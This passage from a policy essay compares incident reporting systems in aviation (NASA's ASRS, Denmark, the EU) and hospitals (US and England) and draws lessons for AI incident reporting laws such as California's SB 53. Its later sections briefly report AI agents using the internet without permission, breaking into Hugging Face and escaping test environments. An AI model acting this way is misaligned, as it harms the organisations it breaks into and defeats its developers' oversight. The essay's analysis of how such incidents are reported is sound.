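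6. Some reports enter a public database, where "ZZZ" replaces the name of the airport. Others appear as lessons in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

The telephone call addresses a weakness of the written reports that AI and cyber laws require. An analyst can ask a tired pilot why an instruction was confusing while there is still a chance to ask. California's form for AI incidents has four items, none of which is about causes.

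NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. In 2023, it warned that pilots could misread the markings on a taxiway at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met official standards, but that it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway. Another alert, about a discrepancy between two navigation charts, led the FAA to have them corrected. These cases are small, but they show reports leading to fixes. Such examples are harder to find in the records of breach notification or cyber reporting.

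Connell said in 2018 that only about 7% of reports reached the public database, and that the system's funding had been flat since 1997. Average monthly intake in 2017 was about three times the March 1996 figure. Analysts still sort every report into broad categories and combine multiple accounts of one event into a single record, which prevents some of the double counting that affects crash and AI incident databases.

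### Two kinds of protection

Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, written while he directed the system, distinguishes two promises to reporters. "Use immunity" means that the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. "Transactional immunity" protects the person even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way, such as from a controller. The FAA may then record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

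- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they filed the report within ten days.

The returned strip provides that proof. A pilot can stay anonymous unless the FAA opens a case, and can then show the strip to avoid the penalty.

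The reporting formula from the first section shows why this works. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot sees a 5% chance that the FAA will discover a mistake, that a suspension would cost $20,000 in lost pay, and that filing a report takes $100 worth of time. Filing is worthwhile because it avoids an expected loss of $1,000. If the FAA had no other way to discover mistakes, the waiver would be worth nothing. A promise of leniency therefore works best alongside radar, witnesses and other sources of evidence.

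Self-protection is not the only motive. According to Connell, about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules.

In 1979, the FAA wrote use immunity into its regulations and narrowed the waiver of penalties. Reynard thought a reporting system might succeed without the waiver but not without use immunity. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a law review article by Eisenbraun, raises the same issue in its subtitle, which asks whether immunity is "the vital provision". The growth in monthly reports from about 400 in the early days to 2,568 in March 1996 and 8,846 in February 2026 is consistent with Reynard's view. But the FAA never removed the waiver completely, so nobody knows how many pilots would report without it.

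### Crimes, accidents and other required reports

NASA sends reports that describe a crime to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It leaves the reporter's name on both kinds of report, and both lose the protection of the system. NASA tells the reporters where their reports went.

Filing with NASA does not excuse anyone from other reporting duties, including mandatory accident reporting. A NASA (2017) presentation slide assigns injury and fatal accidents to the FAA and NTSB, while ASRS focuses on the events that precede them. Researchers looking for confusing procedures can learn from a report without identifying the pilot, but accident investigators need names, wreckage and a complete list of crashes.

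Many airlines also run their own programmes, in which staff report mistakes to their employer with some protection from FAA discipline. NASA's *ASRS* warns that liability can distort these programmes and that a company may suppress findings that make it look bad. Most of these programmes share their reports with NASA, which reduces the risk that a lesson will stay inside one company, as United's did in 1974. The airline can send NASA a copy electronically, so the pilot need not write the account twice.

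### Denmark makes reporting both compulsory and safe

In 1997, a freedom of information law required Denmark's aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director at the regulator. In 2000, the head of the air traffic controllers' association explained on national television what was keeping controllers from reporting, and a parliamentary committee took up the problem.

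Denmark's parliament changed the law unanimously, and the new reporting system began in August 2001. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) lists three principles: failing to report is illegal, disclosing a report is illegal, and the authorities may not prosecute people based on what they report. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, the reporter is also protected from disciplinary action if the report arrives within 72 hours. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse, and an employer may still retrain someone whose report reveals a lack of skill.

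The best-known result comes from Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control company, where controllers' reports rose from 15 to 980 in a year. These figures appear in a guide by GAIN Working Group E, an international group on aviation safety, but the two numbers do not count the same thing.

| What the figures count | Year before | First year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports from controllers | 15 | 980 | 65 times as many |
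| Losses of separation (aircraft too close together) | 15 | 40–50 | About 3 times as many |

The 15 earlier reports all appear to have concerned losses of separation. The new rules also required controllers to report events such as equipment failures, aircraft departing from their clearances and unauthorised entries onto runways. Most of the 980 reports therefore concerned events that the earlier figure did not include.

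Controllers' reports still tripled. Danish airspace is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in one year, so controllers had probably left many close calls unreported. Reports from pilots, who already had a reporting system, rose by over 75%. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, of which about 24%, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control. That is close to Naviair's total, though the two figures cover different periods.

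Denmark made reporting compulsory as well as confidential. Naviair also set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, introduced electronic forms, briefed its controllers in person and told each reporter what the investigation had found. The Danish figures therefore cannot show the effect of immunity separately from the effects of the new duty, the easier form or the evidence that someone was reading the reports.

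Two drops in reporting provide better evidence about fear. Danish reports halved after the forced disclosure of 1997. At Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998, a Delta aircraft had to abandon its take-off to avoid hitting a Boeing 747 that a tug was pulling across the runway. A criminal case found three controllers partly to blame, and although the court did not punish them, controllers then filed half as many reports, according to the journalist Moxon. Each is only one before-and-after comparison, but both drops came after people saw what could happen to a report or its author.

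### How overlap helped in Denmark

The Danish rules also make overlapping duties useful. If a controller's mistake brings an aircraft too close to another, both the pilot and the controller must report it. The pilot's report does not incriminate the controller, provided that the controller also reports the event. A controller who stays silent gives up this immunity and is likely to be found out. The pilot's duty to report therefore raises the chance of discovery without increasing the risk to a controller who reports honestly.

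The Danish arrangement removes much of the legal risk that each extra report adds, at least for individuals. An AI company that reports one failure to three states gets no comparable protection.

Denmark also shows that a neutral recipient is not always necessary. Danish reports go to the aviation regulator, and the law limits what the regulator can do with them. Inside Naviair, only incident investigators can see controllers' reports, and they may give managers a reporter's name only in cases of poor competence, gross negligence or substance abuse.

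Reynard argued that compulsory reports might be superficial, because people fill in the blanks without caring about the result. Danish officials did learn from compulsory reports that runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission, mostly involved leisure pilots at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The regulator ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to nine in 2006.

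The campaign may have caused the rise by teaching pilots what to report. The later fall is more encouraging, because the system still averaged about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year up to March 2007, slightly more than in 2002. But private pilots could have become less willing to report this mistake, and the numbers for it are small.

### The European system

In 2003 the EU adopted a directive requiring every member state to have a compulsory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system, much like Denmark's. The main law is now Regulation 376/2014. According to *Aviation Safety Reporting in Support of Safety Intelligence* (2026), a paper by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, the regulation covers any event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or "if not corrected or addressed, could endanger" them. It therefore includes near misses, whereas the EU AI Act defines an incident as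 serious only if it leads to harm.

The duty applies to individuals as well as organisations. Pilots, controllers, engineers and ground staff must report listed kinds of event, usually to their employer, within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. The employer investigates and passes reports on to the national aviation authority or EASA. People may report other events voluntarily. EASA runs a separate confidential channel for allegations of malpractice, which a mechanic could use to report their own employer. The channel accepts anonymous reports and has legal safeguards against disclosure in court.

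A shared website offers five forms, for flight operations, technical faults, air traffic control, airports and private flying. Large companies can upload reports directly from their own systems. All reports use the same categories for events and causes, and they go into a central European database that authorities can search for patterns across borders. The database received more than 350,000 reports in 2024.

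Aviation authorities have built much of what European governments could not agree on for cyber incidents. Their task was easier partly because the website connects authorities that all want to prevent crashes, while a cyber portal would have to serve authorities with different aims. Aviation authorities could also base their categories on an existing system from the UN's aviation agency. The aviation rules exclude security breaches that other laws cover, so an airline hit by a cyberattack may still have to report elsewhere.

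### Do more reports mean safer flying?

EASA treats a rising number of reports as a sign of a healthy safety culture. So does skeyes, the Belgian air traffic control company, whose *More reporting, reflecting a safety culture well anchored* celebrates 2,029 reports in 2025, 20 times as many as 15 years earlier. But when reports fell in a programme for American charter airlines, the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* called the decline an encouraging sign that members had fixed problems. If organisations can present both a rise and a fall as good news, readers can learn little about safety from the number of reports.

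The charter programme received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. The foundation offered several explanations for the drop, including better training and the end of winter weather, but acknowledged that fewer employees might be taking part. AINonline (2025) suggests that lower participation could be the more likely explanation, because reports to other programmes had stayed high. The foundation plans to watch for reporting fatigue, though it has not published evidence that staff are tired of reporting.

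The number of reports also depends on the amount of flying. Reports to NASA fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. EASA adjusts for this by dividing reports by airport traffic. Its rate stayed between 32 and 35 reports per 1,000 take-offs and landings over the four years it describes, which suggests that the record total in 2024 came more from increased traffic than from a change in safety or willingness to report.

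Reports also come only from people who choose to write them or to obey a duty to report. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, and its *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify them. In February 2026, pilots for airlines and air taxis filed 53% of ASRS reports and controllers filed 3%. American controllers have a separate programme, which may explain part of the gap. But FlightGlobal reported concern that fear of employers or prosecution was discouraging controllers in Europe from using a voluntary system dominated by pilots.

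From the early 2000s, NASA interviewed nearly 30,000 pilots in a survey meant to measure safety without relying on volunteered reports. According to GAO's *Aviation Safety*, the survey's design followed accepted principles, but the results might not have represented all pilots. NASA ended the project in 2005 and did not release the data until December 2007, after pressure from Congress and the press. In *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against political interference in science, accuses the agency of protecting airlines from bad publicity. NASA has always protected people who report to ASRS, but this episode suggests that an agency can keep their trust and still hesitate to publish uncomfortable results.

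Fatal crashes have become much rarer since 1974, but confidential reporting is only one possible cause. After the TWA crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground, changed how controllers issue clearances, and revised the charts. The equipment requirement was due to take effect in December 1975, before NASA had received any reports. The FAA credits this technology and its successors with helping to cut such crashes from one in three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. The Flight Safety Foundation calls the newer version of the equipment a key contributor to the fall in fatal accidents.

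NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents its system has prevented. It says reports contributed to several changes in aviation, including a 1981 rule against distracting conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of flight. Individual cases like the Los Angeles taxiway are more persuasive than the crash rate because we can trace the warning from the reporter to the repair.

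### Which conditions AI shares

Railways, hospitals and other industries have copied the NASA model, and some people want to copy it for AI. But pilots report partly to protect a personal licence, which AI engineers do not have. Engineers are more likely to fear losing their job or being sued for revealing confidential information, and a regulator cannot remove those fears by waiving its own penalties. Denmark's ban on disciplining reporters, or the European channel for allegations against an employer, would suit their situation better.

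Reports under the new AI laws are also less separated from enforcement than the aviation reports sent to NASA. In Illinois, for example, AI reports will go directly to the attorney general. A neutral public body could receive near-miss reports instead, or lawmakers could follow Denmark and restrict how regulators use those reports. Accascina notes that one industry proposal for sharing AI findings gives no role to an international public institution comparable to NASA.

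Outsiders are less likely to detect incidents in AI than in aviation. A controller can often see an aircraft enter the wrong airspace, so the pilot has a reason to report before the FAA gets in touch. A commenter on Accascina's article pointed out that no outsider has a similar view of AI systems. The victims Anthropic reached after the break-ins of 2026, for example, had not noticed them. The commenter also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after those break-ins. Confidentiality could make an engineer less afraid to report, but it would not add the risk of being discovered, which is what makes the FAA's waiver valuable to pilots.

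Lessons from one pilot's report often apply to others because thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft into the same airports. Frontier AI developers build different models and replace them often, so the exact cause of one failure may not exist elsewhere. But they share some weaknesses. Anthropic and Meta both had incidents in tests involving the contractor Irregular, and a warning about how Irregular set up internet access could have helped both. Businesses that use the same model have even more in common, like airlines that fly the same aircraft. There are also enough of these businesses for a report to remain anonymous, whereas there are too few frontier developers.

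Lawsuits are the hardest part of the comparison between aviation and AI. NASA's system deals mainly with events that hurt nobody, which Reynard considered one reason people speak freely. The FAA's waiver does not stop a passenger from suing an airline. An AI failure that has injured someone or damaged another company resembles an aviation accident, which NASA's protections do not cover. Under similar rules, a Cruise engineer who reported the 2023 dragging would have had no immunity, and the Hugging Face break-in might have gone to prosecutors.

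Confidential reporting is better suited to near misses at AI companies. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the internet without permission, about six weeks before other agents broke into Hugging Face. As far as the public record shows, the agent's actions had not yet caused any losses outside the company. A confidential report then could have warned other developers while the legal risk was still low, provided that someone at OpenAI recognised what the team had seen and was free to describe it.

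## Mandatory and confidential reporting in hospitals

Denmark used one aviation law to make reporting compulsory and protect the reporter. American hospitals have separate channels for the two. State laws require hospitals to report certain serious harm to patients, partly so that officials can hold the hospitals accountable. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals send candid accounts of their mistakes to a confidential recipient that cannot punish them. Both channels often cover the same event, and courts have disagreed for more than a decade about whether a document used to meet state requirements can keep its federal protection.

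### How hospitals came to have two channels

In *To Err Is Human*, published around the start of 2000, the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year, mostly because of faulty systems rather than reckless individuals. It recommended mandatory reporting of serious harm and protected, voluntary reporting of lesser errors.

No federal standard requires a state to collect such reports. *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* (2012), by the federal health department's Office of Inspector General, found that 25 states and the District of Columbia were doing so by 2008. Of these 26 systems, 23 routinely investigated reports, and 18 used them to send warnings or lessons to hospitals. According to JD Supra (2012), only three used the standard national list of serious events, and the other 23 used their own.

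The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created the confidential channel, and the first patient safety organisations began work in 2008. These organisations can be private or public, and hospitals choose whether to work with one. Regulators, accreditors and health insurers cannot run them. The hospital collects accounts of errors in a "patient safety evaluation system" and sends them to the organisation, which looks for patterns and advises on fixes. With a few exceptions, courts and regulators cannot demand this material, which the law calls "patient safety work product", and nobody can use it as evidence against the hospital.

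### Why states heard about 1% of harm

The inspector general's office first measured how much harm occurred, without relying on hospitals' reports. Doctors reviewed the medical records of 780 patients who were in hospital in October 2008 and covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The office then asked the hospitals about 293 harmful events and found that they had reported three, or about 1%, to a state reporting system.

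| What happened to the harm events | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| They occurred in a state with no reporting system | 40% |
| The state had a system, but its criteria excluded them | 49% |
| The state required a report, and the hospital did not file one | 11% |
| The hospital reported them | 1% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The 1% figure can make concealment look more widespread than it was, because about 88% of the events fell under no state reporting requirement. Of the 35 events that hospitals did have to report, they reported three, or 9%.

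Wider criteria brought in more reports but would not have solved the problem by themselves. Pennsylvania, where 22 of the 35 events occurred, required hospitals to report every harm event, however minor. Its hospitals reported three of the 22: an allergic reaction, a fall and a pressure sore. The other states mostly required reports only of serious events, and their hospitals reported none of the remaining 13.

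Of the 32 events that hospitals failed to report, 31 were also missing from the hospital's own incident system. Six of the 32 contributed to a patient's death. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that hospitals were mostly failing to identify harm, rather than hiding harm they knew about. Administrators said staff often saw these events as expected side effects of treatment.

The reporting formula in the first section assumes that an organisation knows what has happened and then decides whether to disclose it. In most of these cases, the hospital's management probably never faced that decision, so a second or third regulator imposing the same kind of duty would have received no report either.

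### What hospitals notice now

The office repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, who had suffered 299 harm events. In 2023, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of those events. The hospitals had not captured 49% of these events in their incident reporting or other surveillance systems, and the office could not tell whether they had captured another 16%, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals miss almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Hospitals had clearly captured the remaining 94 events, or 35%.

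In the earlier study, hospitals missed 86%. The office sees the change as a sign of improvement, and it may be, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The first study covered incident reporting systems, while the second also counted other kinds of surveillance. If hospitals had also missed all the unclear cases, the later figure would be 65%.

Staff most often failed to record an event because they did not consider it harm (46% of missed events). For 18%, recording such events was not standard practice. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* puts the latter figure at 16% and adds that staff found about 20% hard to distinguish from the patient's illness. Hospitals acknowledged that they should have captured about 8%. A narrow definition of harm can therefore limit reporting both when a nurse decides whether to tell the hospital and when the hospital decides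 whether to tell the state.

Recording an event did not guarantee that anyone learned from it. Advisory Board reports that of the 48 captured events whose handling the study examined, hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. Most of the events that dropped out of the five steps from failure to fix did so before any outside agency could have been involved.

### Confusion or deliberate silence?

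A companion study, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 patient harm events they had captured, and that hospitals had reported five.

| Who required the report | Captured events that hospitals had to report | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's administrator, CMS | 9 | 4 |
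| States | 8 | 1 |
| Either (two events fell under both) | 15 | 5 |

These hospitals had noticed the harm, so failure to recognise it cannot explain the missing reports. The events they did not report to states included two that contributed to deaths and two that caused permanent harm. In the 2012 study, by contrast, hospitals reported three of the four reportable events that their own systems had captured. The numbers are too small to show that hospitals have become less willing to report, but they show that better detection does not automatically produce more reports.

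The office blames confusion for part of the gap. One hospital did not report a gut infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but the office's doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Another patient died after waiting five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue, and the hospital's staff could not confirm whether anyone had told the state. The office counted such "don't know" cases as unreported. It asked in 2023 about patients from 2018, so some hospitals may have filed reports and lost track of them.

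Neither study could measure deliberate silence well. A hospital is unlikely to tell a federal inspector that it broke the law on purpose. A missing internal record is also ambiguous, because a nurse may have seen no error or may have recognised one and feared the consequences of reporting it. Some patients had needed life-sustaining treatment, so staff plainly knew that something had gone wrong, even if they did not consider it reportable harm.

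The reporting rate was higher under the duty to CMS (four out of nine) than under the state duties (one out of eight). CMS uses one set of criteria nationwide, while each state has its own, and hospitals that don't report to CMS can lose Medicare payments. The difference in rates is weak evidence, but it fits the view that a common definition backed by financial incentives works better than several definitions without them. Financial incentives can also encourage hospitals to classify events favourably, and the office raised concerns in 2017 about hospitals departing from the federal definitions of infections.

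### How a state duty can remove federal protection

The 2005 law protects material that a hospital prepares for and sends to a patient safety organisation, as well as analysis done within the hospital's evaluation system. It does not protect medical records, other "original" records, or information that the hospital collects separately. The Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), which contains the rule implementing the law, explains that a hospital must meet its state duties with information from outside the protected system.

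This becomes difficult when one document serves both purposes. Suppose a nurse writes that a patient received ten times the right dose at 10:40, and adds that staff had been ignoring the pump's alarms for weeks. The state wants to know about the overdose. A patient safety organisation and the patient's lawyer can both learn more from the comment about the alarms.

*Tibbs v. Bunnell* (Scott, 2014), a Kentucky Supreme Court case, concerned a report of this kind. Luvetta Goff died during spine surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital in January 2011, and a surgical nurse entered a report the same day. The hospital wrote all its incident reports in software belonging to its patient safety organisation, which received them automatically every 45 days. When Goff's estate asked for the report, her surgeons replied that federal law protected it.

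Justice Scott, writing for three justices, disagreed. Kentucky requires hospitals to create and keep incident investigation reports, but not to send each one to the state. Scott relied on this rule to conclude that information normally found in such a report did not become privileged just because the hospital stored it in a protected database. A judge would have to read the document privately and separate the required information from the rest. A duty to keep records can therefore remove protection from a document even if no regulator reads it.

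In a 2012 Illinois case that the opinion discusses, an appeals court let the pharmacy chain Walgreens withhold its reports of errors by three pharmacists. Walgreens kept those reports in a single system and sent them to a patient safety organisation, much as the Kentucky hospital did. But Illinois did not require pharmacies to file such reports, so no state duty removed the protection.

Two Kentucky justices dissented. They agreed that Goff's family was entitled to the facts, but thought the family should get them from the hospital's state-required records. They warned that hospitals would stop taking part in the protected system if judges could search it. A patient safety organisation and the country's main doctors' association filed a brief asking the US Supreme Court to step in, arguing that the ruling undermined the 2005 law (Univ. HealthSystem Safety Intelligence PSO and AMA, 2015).

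### The 2016 guidance and Kentucky's compromise

In May 2016, HHS issued guidance describing two ways hospitals appeared to be abusing the privilege. Some kept state-required records only in the protected system, then refused to release them. Others made the required record, copied it into the protected system, destroyed the original and claimed that the surviving copy was privileged. HHS said that the record remained open to disclosure in both cases, and told hospitals to meet their external obligations outside the protected system.

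Groups representing hospitals and doctors disagreed about what this meant, according to Medical Economics' *New PSWP narrows providers definition privileged information*. A hospital that follows the advice has to write two accounts of the same event, one that a plaintiff may read and one for its patient safety organisation. The hospital has a reason to write the first defensively, but it can be candid in the second.

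Keller (2016), in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse*, turned the guidance into a workable test four months later. The case concerned a woman who died after keyhole surgery, and whose husband wanted every report about her. The Kentucky Supreme Court noted that fewer than half of its justices had agreed on the reasoning in the Goff case, so that reasoning was not binding. It then chose a middle course:

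1. The hospital must show that it has met its state reporting and record-keeping duties.
2. If it has, the trial judge has no reason to look inside the protected system.
3. If it has not, the judge may look inside and release whatever a state report would normally contain.

Under this test, mandatory and confidential reporting support each other. A hospital keeps its private analysis out of court by filing its state report properly, and risks having a judge read the analysis if it skips the report. Danish controllers similarly lose their protection if they don't report.

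The compromise depends on how much the state requires hospitals to report. If a state required only the time, place and injury, the nurse's remark about ignored alarms could stay protected. If it required a full analysis of causes, that analysis would be a state record, and the hospital would have no protected place to write candidly about causes unless the state protected the report itself. Requiring more detail may therefore give the regulator more information but leave less for confidential learning.

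The Kentucky Supreme Court returned to the distinction in December 2025, in a case about a patient's fall. According to Jackson Kelly's *Kentucky Supreme Court Peer Review Privilege Decision re Hospital Root Cause Analysis*, the court found that a root cause analysis was protected partly because the hospital had prepared it for a patient safety organisation and sent it there. Stites & Harbison's *Kentucky Supreme Court Clarifies Privilege for Hospital Incident Reports* describes the ruling as separating routine regulatory reports from privileged safety work. Reaching this point in one state took more than eleven years from the first ruling.

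### Florida's right to know

Florida's conflict was sharper because its constitution gives patients a right to hospital records. Voters approved that right in 2004 as Amendment 7. It covers any "adverse medical incident", including near misses, which could have caused an injury but did not. Separately, hospitals must report certain severe injuries to a state agency within 15 days.

When Southern Baptist Hospital in Jacksonville was sued, it handed over some reports and withheld others that it had placed in its protected system. A Florida appeals court sided with the hospital in 2015, reasoning that federal law overrode Amendment 7. The Florida Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2017 in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital*. It reasoned that the reports had a "dual purpose" because Florida law required hospitals to create and keep them, so the federal privilege did not apply. The US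 Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October (Baker Donelson, *Peer Review Not Protected*).

Hospitals could still protect other reports after the ruling. In *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Wiles* (Nordby, 2022), the appeals court considered a report that an employee wrote 12 days after the birth of a baby who had trouble breathing and was later diagnosed with cerebral palsy. The court held that the report was privileged because the hospital had sent it to its patient safety organisation, which Southern Baptist had not done with its reports, and because the event was not one of the injuries that Florida required hospitals to report.

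A report about a less serious event can therefore be safer than one about a severe event, because the state is not entitled to it. Similarly, NASA's protections in aviation cover incidents but not accidents. But the American Association for Justice's *Wiles v. Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc* (2023), a trial lawyers' brief supporting the family, treated the hospital's report as required by state record-keeping rules, even though the hospital never filed it with the agency. The appeals court had asked the Florida Supreme Court to decide whether the report was privileged and, if so, whether federal law overrode Amendment 7.

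Federal judges have been more generous to hospitals. In a Florida doctor's discrimination suit against the health company BayCare, a federal appeals court considered quality files that the company used for more than one purpose (Brasher, 2024). Katten's *11th Circuit Rejects Sole Purpose Argument as Basis for Denying Privilege Protections* explains that the court held it "does not matter" whether a hospital had several purposes, provided that the documents record the deliberations or analysis of its protected system. Those files differ from the incident reports in the Southern Baptist case, so the rulings may be compatible. A Florida hospital still cannot be sure, when an employee writes a report, whether a state or federal court will later review it.

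### What the confidential channel has delivered

Despite the uncertainty, more than half of acute care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation by 2019. Nearly all of those found it valuable, but about a quarter had trouble with the legal protections. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that some hospitals still don't take part because they fear lawsuits, and that others take part but hold back reports. State inspectors working for Medicare have sometimes asked hospitals for protected material, which adds to the mistrust. Patient advocates told the office that hospitals might be reporting events to these organisations purely to hide them from families. The office interviewed only five patient safety organisations, four hospitals and a few experts, so it could not measure how common these problems were.

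Learning at the national level has suffered most. NASA's aviation system has one recipient and one database, whereas hospitals can choose among many patient safety organisations (108 in 2023), which describe events in different ways. These organisations may pass data to a national network, but only three did in 2022. The network received 200,110 reports that year, while one organisation told the office that it collects 500,000 a year. Hospitals worried that the network would share events with regulators, and the organisations saw little benefit in the broad statistics they got back.

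Duplicate work also contributed. One patient safety organisation told the HHS Office of Inspector General that its hospitals already report patients' falls to Medicare, which uses the data to adjust payments. The organisation needs different facts to work out how to prevent falls, so hospitals have to collect a second set of data. This is one of the few direct accounts of a mandatory duty crowding out voluntary reporting. A common form would help only partly, because preventing falls requires details that an agency setting payments does not need, such as whether the bed rail was down.

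The office recommended aligning the definitions of harm, and the two agencies responsible agreed. The recommendation was still open in 2026.

### England's two million reports a year

England created a single national collection of patient safety reports, which American hospitals lack, but it received too many reports for people to read them all. The National Reporting and Learning System opened in 2003 and accepted reports of any patient safety incident, including near misses. By the late 2010s it was receiving more than two million a year.

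England also handled one overlap sensibly. When hospitals became legally bound in 2010 to notify the health care regulator of serious incidents, in practice they could comply by reporting to the national system, which passed the cases on to the regulator. This spared hospitals a second form. But a separate national database for managing serious incidents remained, so hospitals still had to enter some events twice.

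If a trained reader spent five minutes on each report, two million reports would take about 167,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 100 people, not counting follow-up calls or the study of patterns. The national team instead had clinicians review the reports that hospitals had graded as death or severe harm, about one in 200, and searched the rest for particular problems. The clinicians still had around 10,000 serious cases a year to review.

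This was overload, which is easier to demonstrate than reporting fatigue because volume alone cannot show that readers became less attentive. The practical result may be similar, though. Sorting reports by the harm that occurred puts near misses at the back of the queue, even though a main reason for collecting them was to learn from them before anyone was hurt. A mistake that would have killed a patient if a nurse had not noticed it might be graded "no harm".

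The system did lead to useful warnings. Nasal feeding tubes can enter the lungs instead of the stomach, and liquid food can then kill the patient. National bodies issued alerts about this in 2005, 2011 and 2013. In a fourth alert, in 2016, NHS Improvement counted 95 cases since September 2011 in which food or medicine had gone into the lungs or the space around them. Hospitals had used more than three million of these tubes in that time, so the error was rare, but it continued long after the danger was well known. The national team needed to know why the earlier instructions had failed on the ward, and more reports of misplaced tubes would have taught it little.

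### Macrae's criticism and the redesign

Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in both airlines and hospitals, argued in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that health care had copied the most visible part of aviation's approach, collecting reports, and neglected the investigation and repair that made the reports useful. Hospitals and officials treated a large number of reports as an achievement in itself. In Macrae's view, a report should prompt someone to ask questions, and a good system picks out the events that most deserve an inquiry. He also warned against using report counts to measure how safe a hospital is.

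Macrae's article argued from experience of such systems, not from an experiment, so it did not show that collecting fewer reports would have led to better investigations. A narrow system can miss the first signs of a new danger. But the American figures support his main complaint. Hospitals there investigated only about a third of the captured events that the 2025 study examined, even without anything like the volume of reports collected nationally in England.

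England has since replaced its old reporting system, which closed in 2024, with a new service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. The health service designed it to also replace the separate database of serious incidents, and to use machine learning to help staff search written accounts. This may make it easier to find near misses in reports that no one has time to read, although software can only find what the reporter wrote down.

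Before the rules changed in 2022, hospitals had to investigate every event that met the definition of a serious incident, usually within 60 working days, which encouraged them to produce many similar reports on similar events. Under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, they can study a group of falls together or spend more time on one unusual case. However, a hospital may also decide that there is little to learn from its most embarrassing failure. Researchers can't judge whether the change worked by counting investigations, because hospitals are meant to carry out fewer of some kinds under the framework.

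England also created a national investigator for health care, as Macrae and the psychologist Charles Vincent had proposed in 2014. It began work in 2017 and became an independent statutory body in 2023. The law now protects what witnesses tell its investigators, and generally only the High Court can order disclosure. Hospitals have a separate legal duty to tell patients when care has seriously harmed them. A patient can learn the facts from the hospital while a nurse explains the causes to someone who cannot discipline her. Kentucky's judges reached much the same division after years of lawsuits. A 2025 review for the government recommended moving the investigator into the health care regulator, which would put the people who hear those explanations in the same organisation as the people who can act against a hospital.

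## Proposals for joining up AI incident reporting

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several ways to organise AI incident reports. Some proposals would cut duplicate filings, while others would make companies more willing to write frankly or help lessons reach other developers. American hospitals spent years in court finding out which of their incident reports were confidential, and AI companies have no comparable case law yet. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers who want to harmonize cyber reporting need to tie it to the purposes it serves. The same applies to AI, because a report meant to warn engineers needs a full account of causes, whereas one meant to hold a company responsible mainly needs proof of what it did and when.

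### California's offer to accept a federal rule

SB 53 already contains one remedy for duplication. It is a form of deemed compliance that would let a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead of California's. The law's text, in Counsel Stack's copy, sets out the steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
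2. A developer declares to the office that it intends to follow the federal document.
3. California treats the developer as complying with its reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If the developer falls short of that standard, it violates California law.
4. If the federal document stops meeting the conditions, the office must revoke the regulation.

Because a guidance document can qualify, California could give legal force to federal advice that companies are otherwise free to ignore. This would affect only developers that opt in, and they could break state law by not following the advice.

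The clause would save developers from filing a report, but California might never learn what happened. The federal document does not have to require reports to the state, and the office's annual report covers only incidents that the office has reviewed. If every developer reported to the federal government instead, the annual report could be empty even after several serious failures. CIRCIA, the federal cyber reporting law, guards against this by letting a company skip a report only if the two agencies have agreed to share reports, but SB 53 has no such condition.

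No federal text clearly qualified at the end of November 2026. Fischer and Presta (2026) found in *AI Goes Off Script* that no federal law clearly required companies to report AI agents that break out of their test environments. The cyber rule under White House review concerns attacks on critical infrastructure, so it would probably fail the catastrophic-risk test. The best candidate is a set of voluntary practices that three federal agencies published in October.

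### What the October guidance covers

In comments reviewed by the Technology Policy Institute (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, that its definitions of a security incident did not suit cases where an authorised AI agent causes harm. Those definitions centre on threats to a computer system, but the threat can also come from the AI system itself.

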